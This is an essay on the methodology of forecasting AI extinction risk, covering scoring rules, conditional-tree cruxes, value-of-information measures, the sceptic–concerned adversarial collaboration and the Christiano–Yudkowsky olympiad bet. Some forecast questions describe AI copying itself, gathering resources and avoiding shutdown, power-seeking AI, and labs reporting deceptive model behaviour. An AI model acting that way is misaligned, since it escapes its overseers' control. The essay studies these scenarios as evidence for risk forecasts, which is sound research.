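In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that people can forecast extinction as an academic exercise. They object to governments acting on the forecasts, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and nobody can justify these probabilities to a sceptic.

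Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, even though nobody has ever seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory for AI. Counting the deaths that today's AI causes wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that such a count would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, not the systems people are worried about.

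That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that picking the forecasters with the best records wouldn't help a government either, because ordinary records don't show who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the log score would need about a hundred million questions to show reliably which forecaster is better, and the Brier score would need about a trillion.

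These figures depend heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough for the log score. Asking only about rare events would be much faster. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters implies a 95% chance that at least one will happen, so if none does, they have probably been exaggerating. It is harder to find out whether skill at forecasting dam failures or coups carries over to forecasting extinction by AI, because scoring rules can't measure that.

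Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises the related objection that no single outcome could show that a 30% forecast of extinction was wrong. The same is true of any 30% forecast, but an election forecaster can build up a record on many similar questions. The essay recommends dropping the overall number and testing narrower claims, such as whether a given training method makes a model deceptive.

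Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, defends numerical probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024). People who refuse to give a probability still use words like "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. Numbers also show when opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. In the same period, one headline read "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is a good argument for giving probabilities to unusual events, but a weaker one for giving them to extinction, because the invasion question resolved within three months and Metaculus could check the answer.

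The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid relying on some estimate. Suppose a country of 300 million people is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, and a proposed safety rule would cost $15 billion and halve the risk of extinction. Even counting only the country's own citizens, the rule is worth the money if the risk is above 0.001%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both far above the threshold, so the government doesn't need to know which is closer to the truth.

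Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this kind of calculation. When the stakes are so large, a tiny, made-up probability can justify almost any sacrifice, as in Pascal's argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. The claim that the rule would halve the risk is also a guess. They think restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, and a rule that raised the risk would be bad at any level of risk. So a policy's effect on the risk can matter more than the size of the risk, and is no easier to estimate.

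Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where their essay appeared, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also want policies that would help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to reject 3% as a measurement, but that isn't a reason to act as if the risk were close to zero.

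### What a safe year is worth as evidence

Some forecasts of catastrophe lose ground simply because nothing happens. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction every year, the chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the yearly risk is only 0.01%, the chance is 99.95%. Someone who thought these two theories equally likely at the start should, after five safe years, give the 10% theory

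$$\frac{0.59}{0.59+0.9995} \approx 37\%$$

and the other 63%. After ten safe years, the 10% theory is down to 26%, and after twenty it is down to 11%.

Few pessimists expect the same risk every year, however. The timing of the danger makes a large difference to what survival can show:

| Theory | Chance of five safe years | Probability afterwards, after starting level with the 0.01% theory |
|---|---|---|
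| 10% risk every year | 59% | 37% |
| 0.1% risk in the first year, doubling every year | 97% | 49% |
| No risk until superintelligence exists, and it doesn't yet | 100% | 50% |

Under the theory of doubling risk, the next five years are far more dangerous, and if people survive those too, the theory's probability falls to 22%. But if a theory holds that the danger begins only with superintelligence, safe years before then don't lower its probability. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a theory of this kind, so the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone yet is not evidence against it. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can still fail, but that would refute only the date, and the claim that superintelligence is dangerous could still be true.

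Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so survivors will find themselves alive whichever theory is true, and some philosophers conclude that the likelihood ratio is 1. A common reply is the case of a prisoner who is still alive after fifty expert marksmen have fired at him. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The problem hardly arises with disasters that leave many witnesses. If a theory implies that AI accidents will kill thousands of people well before extinction, years without such accidents count against it.

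### Questions to ask about a forecast of catastrophe

Anyone who hears such a forecast can ask the forecaster these questions. They apply equally to optimists, such as people who expect engineers to keep AI under control by fixing problems as they appear.

- **What should people see first?** The answer should be an event that is more likely on the forecaster's theory than on a rival theory, and there are systematic ways of looking for one. "AI will become more capable" is no longer a good answer because most optimists expect that too.

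- **By when?** The forecaster should set a deadline for that event and, if the danger depends on superintelligence, give a probability that it will exist by a particular date.

- **What would lower the estimate, and by how much?** Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and gives an 80% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate to 10.2%. To be consistent, they would have to lower it to 9.2% if the deadline passed without an attack, because 0.8 × 10.2% + 0.2 × 9.2% = 10%. An answer of "nothing would lower it" means that nothing should raise it either.

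## Choosing early events that would change a long-run estimate

In Hickman's example, learning whether a cyberattack had shut down the power grid would change a forecaster's long-run estimate by only a third of a percentage point on average. A forecaster who wants early warning of a catastrophe has to find events that would change the estimate more.

A crux is a shorter-term question whose answer would change a forecaster's estimate on a long-run question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its value of information is how much the forecaster expects the answer to change that estimate.

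### Four numbers that have to agree

Suppose a forecaster puts the long-run risk at 5%. They think of an event that might happen by 2030, give it a 20% chance, and expect that it would raise their estimate to 15%. These numbers determine what the estimate must be if the event doesn't happen, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one:

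$$P(U) = P(c)\,P(U\mid c) + P(\text{not } c)\,P(U\mid \text{not } c).$$

Here *U* is the long-run outcome and *c* is the early event. The forecaster puts the chance of *U* at 5%, the chance of *c* at 20%, and the chance of *U* if *c* happens at 15%. Since 5% = 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5%, the estimate for *U* has to fall to 2.5% if the deadline passes without *c*. A forecaster who finds 2.5% too low should change one of the other three numbers. Someone who expects to be more worried in 2030 whatever happens should be more worried now.

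The same rule limits how far the estimate can rise. An event with a 20% chance can't raise a 5% estimate above 25%, because 20% × 25% already accounts for the whole 5%. A forecaster who would raise it to 30% is giving a 6% chance that both the event and the catastrophe happen, which is more than the 5% they gave the catastrophe overall.

Working through a crux can also change the overall estimate. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes someone who starts at 10% and finds that their more detailed answers imply 13%. This would happen if they gave the early event a 40% chance and put the long-run outcome at 25% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. They then have to decide whether to trust their original 10% or the three estimates that imply 13%.

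The estimate "if it happens" is what the forecaster would believe after learning of the event, which may not match the event's effect on the outcome. For example, a group of superforecasters said their estimates of the chance of extinction would fall, on average, if by 2070 nobody had built an AGI that experts trusted. They probably reasoned that such a world would have no AGI at all.

In the 5% example, the forecaster's estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 10 percentage points and an 80% chance of falling by 2.5, so the expected size of the change is 4 points. If the forecaster learned the final answer, the estimate would have a 5% chance of rising by 95 points and a 95% chance of falling by 5, so the expected size of the change would be 9.5 points. By this measure, the early event is worth 42% as much as the final answer.

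### The same example in bits

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different measure, which is based on the log score. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define the value of information as

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \text{not } c),\,P(U)\big),$$

where

$$D(q,p) = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

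*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same expected gain in bits over a base rate as in the section on regulation. Here the base rate is the present estimate.

If the event happens, the estimate rises from 5% to 15%, a gain of 0.101 bits. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 2.5%, a gain of 0.012 bits. The average gain, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.030 bits. Learning the final answer would provide 0.286 bits, so the event provides 10.3% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues mostly report this percentage because someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain and has few bits to gain from any question.

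The event was worth 42% as much as the final answer on the first measure but only 10.3% as much on this one, because the log score gives little weight to small changes. If the estimate moved only to 10% or 3.75%, the expected change would halve to 2 percentage points, but the value of information would fall from 10.3% of the maximum to 2.8%.

The value of information is also the average reduction in uncertainty across the possible answers. It is an average because a single answer can leave the forecaster less sure. For example, someone whose estimate moves from 5% to 15% has learned something but is less sure of the outcome.

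### Interviews that produced 75 questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues looked for good cruxes for extinction from AI by 2100, which they defined as AI reducing the world's population to below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After giving an overall estimate, each interviewee thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030 and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, then did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. These events formed a conditional tree, a diagram showing how each event would change the probability of the final outcome. Anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

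The interviews led to 75 questions, though the team never finished the wording of about fifteen of them. Eight superforecasters, whose average estimate of extinction was 0.25%, first made one-minute forecasts to help shorten the list. They later spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold Markets. Here are some of the results:

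| Question | Source | Average probability | Average factor by which a yes would multiply the estimate | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is weak, by 2050 | Interview | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking or other parts of life, by 2030 | Interview | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
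| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it can keep superintelligence safe | Popular | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| AI passes a formal Turing test before 2030 | Popular | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster by 2028 | Popular | not given | not given | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular one. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of question were equally informative). Among questions due later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

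The comparison was uneven. The team had picked most of the 13 questions partly because they had looked promising in an earlier round, which included the same superforecasters. It picked the others for their popularity, and people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right.

The top question has three conditions. AI systems must cause more than a million deaths within a year, a panel of experts must find that nobody in control of the systems intended the deaths, and a panel must judge two years later that the world's response had reduced the risk of a repeat by less than 10%. The last condition matters because a disaster alone might not raise someone's estimate of extinction risk. It would show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. If the response is feeble, both the disaster and the response are reasons to raise the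 estimate.

The runner-up event occurs if AI takes away people's control over their lives in any of five ways. AI systems could prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for a year. The other three ways concern travel, internet access, and housing or jobs.

The same interviewee proposed both questions and also the one that a separate group of experts rated highest. Most of the study's best results therefore came from one hour of interviewing, but the team couldn't have known in advance which hour.

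Scores for different questions can't be added together, because the answers may overlap. Seven of the superforecasters therefore estimated the risk of extinction under all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions: the top two, one about shutting down an AI that seeks power, and one about pathogens that could kill everyone. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its present level if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

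### Unlikely disasters and popular milestones

Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic events that were very unlikely. Here is how such an event compares with the one in the 5% example, and with a milestone that has an even chance of happening but says little about the risk:

| Event | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not | Expected change (points) | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
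| The 5% example | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 4.0 | 10.3% |
| Dramatic and very unlikely | 0.1% | 90% | 4.9% | 0.17 | 1.2% |
| Likely but hardly relevant | 50% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 0.13% |

The dramatic event would almost convince the forecaster that catastrophe was coming, but there is a 99.9% chance that the event won't happen and the forecaster will learn next to nothing. The event also accounts for very little of the risk. The chance that both the event and the catastrophe happen is 0.1% × 90%, or 0.09%, less than a fiftieth of the total 5%. In the first example, the chance of both is 3%, more than half the total.

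An unlikely event can score well if much of a forecaster's risk estimate depends on it. One of the eight raters gave the question about people losing control of their lives a 0.5% chance of resolving yes, and said that a yes would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. This scenario accounts for half of that rater's estimated risk, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. For the other seven raters, it scored about 0.5% of the maximum on average.

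Popular milestones can be likely and still change a long-run estimate very little. The raters thought that AI had a good chance of passing the Turing test by 2030, but a pass would have raised their estimates by only about a tenth. A machine that can pass for human in conversation is to be expected whether the future ends well or badly. The small effect depends as much on the raters as on the milestone. They gave 0.14% to a question about machines matching human intelligence before 2040, while experts who were more worried about AI gave it 4.19%.

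Forecasters can often make a question about an extreme event more useful by lowering its threshold, for example from a million deaths to ten thousand. The study's question writers adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions when the answer would otherwise have been almost certain.

A question can score highly without helping anyone make a decision. A government that would restrict AI only if its estimate of the risk passed 50% wouldn't change its policy after the event in the 5% example, since even a yes would leave the estimate at 15%. Only the dramatic event could change its policy. The formula also ignores when a question will resolve. The study's top question may stay open until 2050, and a yes would come only after a million deaths, so a lower-scoring question that resolves in 2030 could be far more useful.

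### How much the ratings can bear

With only eight raters, one person can decide the ranking. Without the rater who gave the runner-up 25%, the average for the seven interview questions due by 2030 would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%. That is still well above the popular questions' average of roughly 0.1%, so the main comparison would hold, but the order of the questions may change. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

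The ratings were also unstable. McCaslin and colleagues compared the one-minute forecasts with the longer ones made two months later and found a correlation of just 0.03 between the scores for questions due by 2030. Every rater gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero in the first round, but it ranked second among these questions in the next. The rater who gave the 25% score had given the same question 1.8% two months earlier. Scores for the later questions were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.99, but largely because one question scored far higher than the others both times.

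Many raters began with answers that broke the consistency rule, and the survey software asked them to try again. The authors of *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* would rather keep such answers, because a forecaster who changes their mind while considering an event has found it informative. But this can make a useless event look valuable. Someone might say 10% overall and then, after more thought, 13% whether or not the event happens. The event makes no difference to them, yet the formula gives it 1.4% of the maximum, five times the score of the best popular question. Forecasters should therefore correct the overall estimate first and calculate the score afterwards. (Anyone who uses the code in that post should also know that it takes logarithms in base 10, so its results need multiplying by 3.3 to be in bits.)

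The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and hours of each rater's time. Experts were happy to suggest events but much less keen to rate them, and each rated question got answers from only four to six experts. The researchers recommend turning only one or two ideas from each interview into full questions, and perhaps using AI to write or filter them. A very small test at a 2023 forecasting event provides a little evidence that AI could do this. People judged cruxes for a question about same-sex marriage in 2050 without knowing who had written them, and on average rated those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from other participants.

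### Whether people update as they said they would

All these scores depend on people's guesses about how they would react to news they haven't received. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether supposing something is true has the same effect as learning it. The experiment asked 60 Princeton students about Bill Clinton's results in closely contested states in the 1992 presidential election. One group saw whether he had won or lost one state, then estimated the chance of the same result in another. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third heard nothing about it.

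| Group | Average estimate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Heard nothing about it | 51% | 0.29 |

Compared with hearing nothing, learning the result raised the average estimate by 13 points, while supposing it raised the estimate by only 2. In two other experiments, which used decks of cards, the average estimates hardly differed, but people who learned a fact about a card were again more accurate than people who supposed it. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) also found that people treat hypothetical evidence as less informative than they should. If forecasters of AI risk do the same, real events will change their minds more than their answers imply, and the scores in the conditional trees study are too low.

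Research on experts gives a reason to expect the opposite. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* summarises Tetlock's findings on how far experts changed their views when events surprised them. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, while "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, moved only 19% as far and in some exercises moved the wrong way. If Bayes' rule required a move from 5% to 15%, the average fox would stop at about 11% and the average hedgehog at about 7%.

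These results are compatible. The students had no stake in how Clinton did in Ohio, while Tetlock's experts had to admit they had been wrong. Forecasters of AI risk are probably more like the experts, especially if they are known for their views. They can at least publish all four numbers, with a date, before the event, so that readers can see if they fail to update.

The direct test would be to ask the same raters again once the questions resolve, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing from 2030. Larger groups could answer in the meantime. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question to the public, along with four of the most informative cruxes, and asked for estimates of extinction conditional on each one. A couple of months later, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which covers the power-seeking question, had only 12 forecasters. They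 forecast 70%, while the study's superforecasters averaged 38%.

None of the 13 interview questions has reached its deadline. Of the ten popular ones, the question about OpenAI has the earliest deadline, June 30, 2027. However, a question can resolve as yes before its deadline, and the interview question about deceptive AI may already qualify. It resolves as yes if a leading lab publicly reports before 2030 that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. AI companies now publish such findings from tests of their own models.

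In 2023 the superforecasters gave a 32% chance that this question would resolve yes, and a yes would have multiplied their estimates of extinction by 3.2 on average. But the interviewee who suggested the question had in mind something worse, where an AI did harm after its release and an investigation found that the harm was no mistake. A rater who pictured that in 2023 has no reason to triple their estimate because of a company's test report, even if the report satisfies the question's wording.

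## Finding a question on which two opposing views disagree

The answer to a question may greatly change one forecaster's estimate without bringing two forecasters closer to agreement. In 2023 two forecasters considered whether at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk from AI. One, under the alias Riley, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, and would have lowered this to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and raised it to 33.8% if they didn't. The other, under the alias Claire, put the chance at one in a billion and wouldn't have changed it either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so Riley and Claire would most likely end up further apart.

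In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call a question like this a divergent crux. They were looking for convergent cruxes, questions whose answers should reduce the disagreement between two people.

### The value of discrimination

Their measure, the value of discrimination, compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. If their estimates of the long-run risk are *a* and *b*, their disagreement in bits is

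$$J(a,b) = D(a,b) + D(b,a) = (a-b)\,\log_2\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

*D* is the divergence from the previous section. *D*(*a*, *b*) is what the second person could expect to gain by adopting the first person's estimate if the first person is right, and *D*(*b*, *a*) is the reverse. The value of discrimination is then

$$\text{VOD} = J(a,b) - \big[\,w\,J(a_{\text{yes}},b_{\text{yes}}) + (1-w)\,J(a_{\text{no}},b_{\text{no}})\,\big],$$

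where *w* is the chance of a yes. The two people usually disagree about that chance as well, so Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of their odds. (They use logarithms in base 10, so their published figures need multiplying by 3.3 to be in bits.)

One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Here is how two participants, Blake and Yael, would have responded:

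| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap (points) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33 = 1.55 bits. That is 0.09 bits less than the current disagreement, or about 5% of the total.

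Rosenberg and colleagues also express the 5.35% reduction in bits as 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between Blake and Yael, by applying the same percentage to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in the table gives 21.7 points, so the expected reduction is about 1.0 point.

If Blake and Yael come to agree more, it will be because the answer is no and Yael becomes less worried, not because they meet in the middle. A yes is less likely and would push them further apart. Blake expects the question to narrow their disagreement, because by Blake's probabilities Yael's estimate should fall by 1.8 points on average. Yael doesn't expect this. By Yael's probabilities, Blake's estimate should hardly move on average, and Yael's own should stay the same, because a person's average expected estimate must equal their current one.

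In general, a question can be a convergent crux, one expected to bring two people's estimates closer together, only if they disagree about how likely a yes is, which also means they could bet on it. If they give a yes the same probability, the value of discrimination can't be positive. Each person's estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by the probability of each answer, average out to their present estimate. When both people use the same weights, the average gap between their estimates can't be smaller than the gap today.

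Two people can disagree sharply about whether an event will happen, and bet a lot of money on it, without the result changing what either thinks about the risk of catastrophe.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, including Riley, Claire, Blake and Yael, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had suggested many of them.

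The two sides disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

For eight weeks they read, argued on a forum and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the end the two camps could summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely moved:

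| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence was partly a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

One sceptic realised that there was about a 50% chance they would change their own estimate in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. By the consistency rule in the previous section, this meant that the estimate was already too low, so they raised it tenfold, to one in ten million.

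The lack of movement doesn't show which camp was right. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader said that an argument is probably weak if it can't move smart people with good forecasting records. But the organisers had picked superforecasters who had already heard the case for AI risk in the earlier tournament and rejected it, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been picked at random. Another reader pointed out that sceptics can appeal to the fact that nothing like this has ever happened, while the other side needs longer arguments to explain why the future will be different.

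### Which questions moved which camp

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. All but one had a deadline around 2030. The table gives the median answers to some of them. The last column is the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove for the median pair of opponents. A minus sign means the answer should add to it.

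| Event | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned estimate if yes / no | Sceptics' estimate if yes / no | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Computing needed for a top AI result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.4% |
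| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.6% |
| US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% | about 0 |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.1% | −5.3% |
| Three of five safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | −10.3% |

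(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to fit together as one person's would.)

Real demonstrations of danger would have changed the sceptics' estimates most. They would have raised their estimate tenfold if evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, and to 1.3% if AI had caused two disasters of increasing size. But they expected to learn little from either question because they thought both events very unlikely. Theoretical progress hardly mattered to them. If most people who had thought carefully about it agreed that some method for making AI safe should work in principle, the median sceptic would have kept the same estimate, while the median concerned participant would have lowered theirs from 25% to 2%.

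Each camp also trusted its own kind of expert. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned camp, it was whether safety researchers would become less worried. This is reasonable, since people whose judgement you trust may have learned something you haven't, but it gives the other camp no reason to change its view.

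The question about testing AI would have made a good bet but a poor crux. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require such tests by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. If a contract paying $1 in that event had been priced at 40 cents, the concerned participant would have expected to make 40 cents by buying one, and the sceptic 30 cents by selling one. Nobody would have learned anything about catastrophe from the result, because neither camp's median estimate of that risk depended on it.

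The two camps largely agreed about how AI's abilities would progress, so forecasts of that progress did little to separate them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. The concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. Questions that resolve by 2030 can't provide much evidence about a disagreement over events centuries away.

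One question about AI's abilities has probably been settled already. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. AI would count as responsible if people had used it to find the key pieces of the solution. Williams reported that in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem. This seems to meet the terms, but a panel will make the final decision. If the panel agrees, the sceptics will have done better by one bit, because their median forecast was 20%, twice the concerned participants' 10%. Based on the medians, a yes should leave the estimates of catastrophe almost exactly where they were at the end of the project, at about 20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the sceptics.

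The question about evaluators resolves yes only if they conclude by December 31, 2030 that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. A report that a model can copy itself wouldn't be enough. If evaluators disagree, a panel has to work out what most of them believe.

Even a clear yes might not have the effect participants predicted. One sceptic, James, objected that models might have the abilities "only barely", and that people would respond by working harder on safety. Two of the concerned participants said a yes would make them less worried, because it would show that the evaluators were doing their job. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that people imagine different events when reading the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI pictures a model resisting a government's attempt to turn it off, while a sceptic pictures something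 harmless that technically satisfies the wording.

With eleven people in each camp, the ranking of the questions is mostly noise. When Rosenberg and colleagues randomly redrew their samples many times, the growth question and the safety researcher question stayed near the top for the concerned. The sceptics' best question beat each of the others about 75% of the time, but the order of most of the rest was close to random. The evaluator question has better support as a convergent crux. One of its two versions was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, and the next best question came first for only seven.

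### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how AI would develop, and they had trouble finding even one question to bet on. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over several years before it became powerful enough to threaten everyone. Yudkowsky thought AI could end the world before any such transformation.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a nearer event that one of them thought likely and the other didn't. Yudkowsky said he would find it very hard to name anything in the next five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%. He rarely gave any interesting event more than 75%, because his theory was about where AI would end up and implied little about the next few years. If they had found an event with that 75% to 25% split, whoever turned out to be right would have outscored the other by 1.6 bits.

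They also tried the opposite approach and looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. He named some that he thought fit Christiano's picture of the future, but Christiano didn't expect them either. For example, Christiano didn't think anyone would spend $10 trillion training a single AI model until after the danger had passed. In his post *imo challenge bet with eliezer* (2022), he reported that they had found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

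They settled for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this far too low and said at least 16%. Christiano's first answer was 4%. He then went through ten past olympiads, imagining a very impressive theorem-proving program, and judged that it could plausibly win gold in two of them, might just manage it in four, and had little chance in the other four. In some years, four correct solutions were enough for gold, and AI would have four attempts between 2022 and 2025. He doubled his estimate to 8%.

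The bet was for what Christiano called epistemic credit, not money. The winner would earn more weight with people deciding whom to believe. The likelihood ratio was 0.16/0.08 = 2 for a gold medal and 0.84/0.92 = 0.91 for no gold.

| Weight given to Yudkowsky before | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 20% | 33% | 19% |

If AI won gold, a reader who had trusted both men equally should move to odds of 2:1 against Christiano, and a reader who had trusted Christiano four times as much should still trust him twice as much. If AI didn't win, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit of evidence, because both men had said that this was the more likely result.

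A bet with money could have the same effect. Suppose each man had $1,000 and they bet at a price of 12%, halfway between their probabilities. Christiano would risk $333 to win $45. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have $1,333 and Christiano $667, again a ratio of 2 to 1.

The result came in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Wei said the model followed the same rules as the human contestants, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

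The bet's deadline was somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano said in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the olympiad. A model that OpenAI announced on July 19 had very probably existed before that month's contest, so Yudkowsky should get his one bit on either reading. Christiano's 8% was still far better than the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament.

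### What the olympiad bet did not test

Even one bit may overstate the strength of this evidence. A reader of Christiano's post objected that neither man had spent much time on the question, and would have shifted the odds by only about 5% after a gold medal. Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable and moved the passage about 2:1 odds into a footnote.

Yudkowsky's forecast was also not specific to his theory. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. If a rival who expected fast progress and a good outcome also gave gold a 16% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result doesn't favor Yudkowsky's theory over the rival's.

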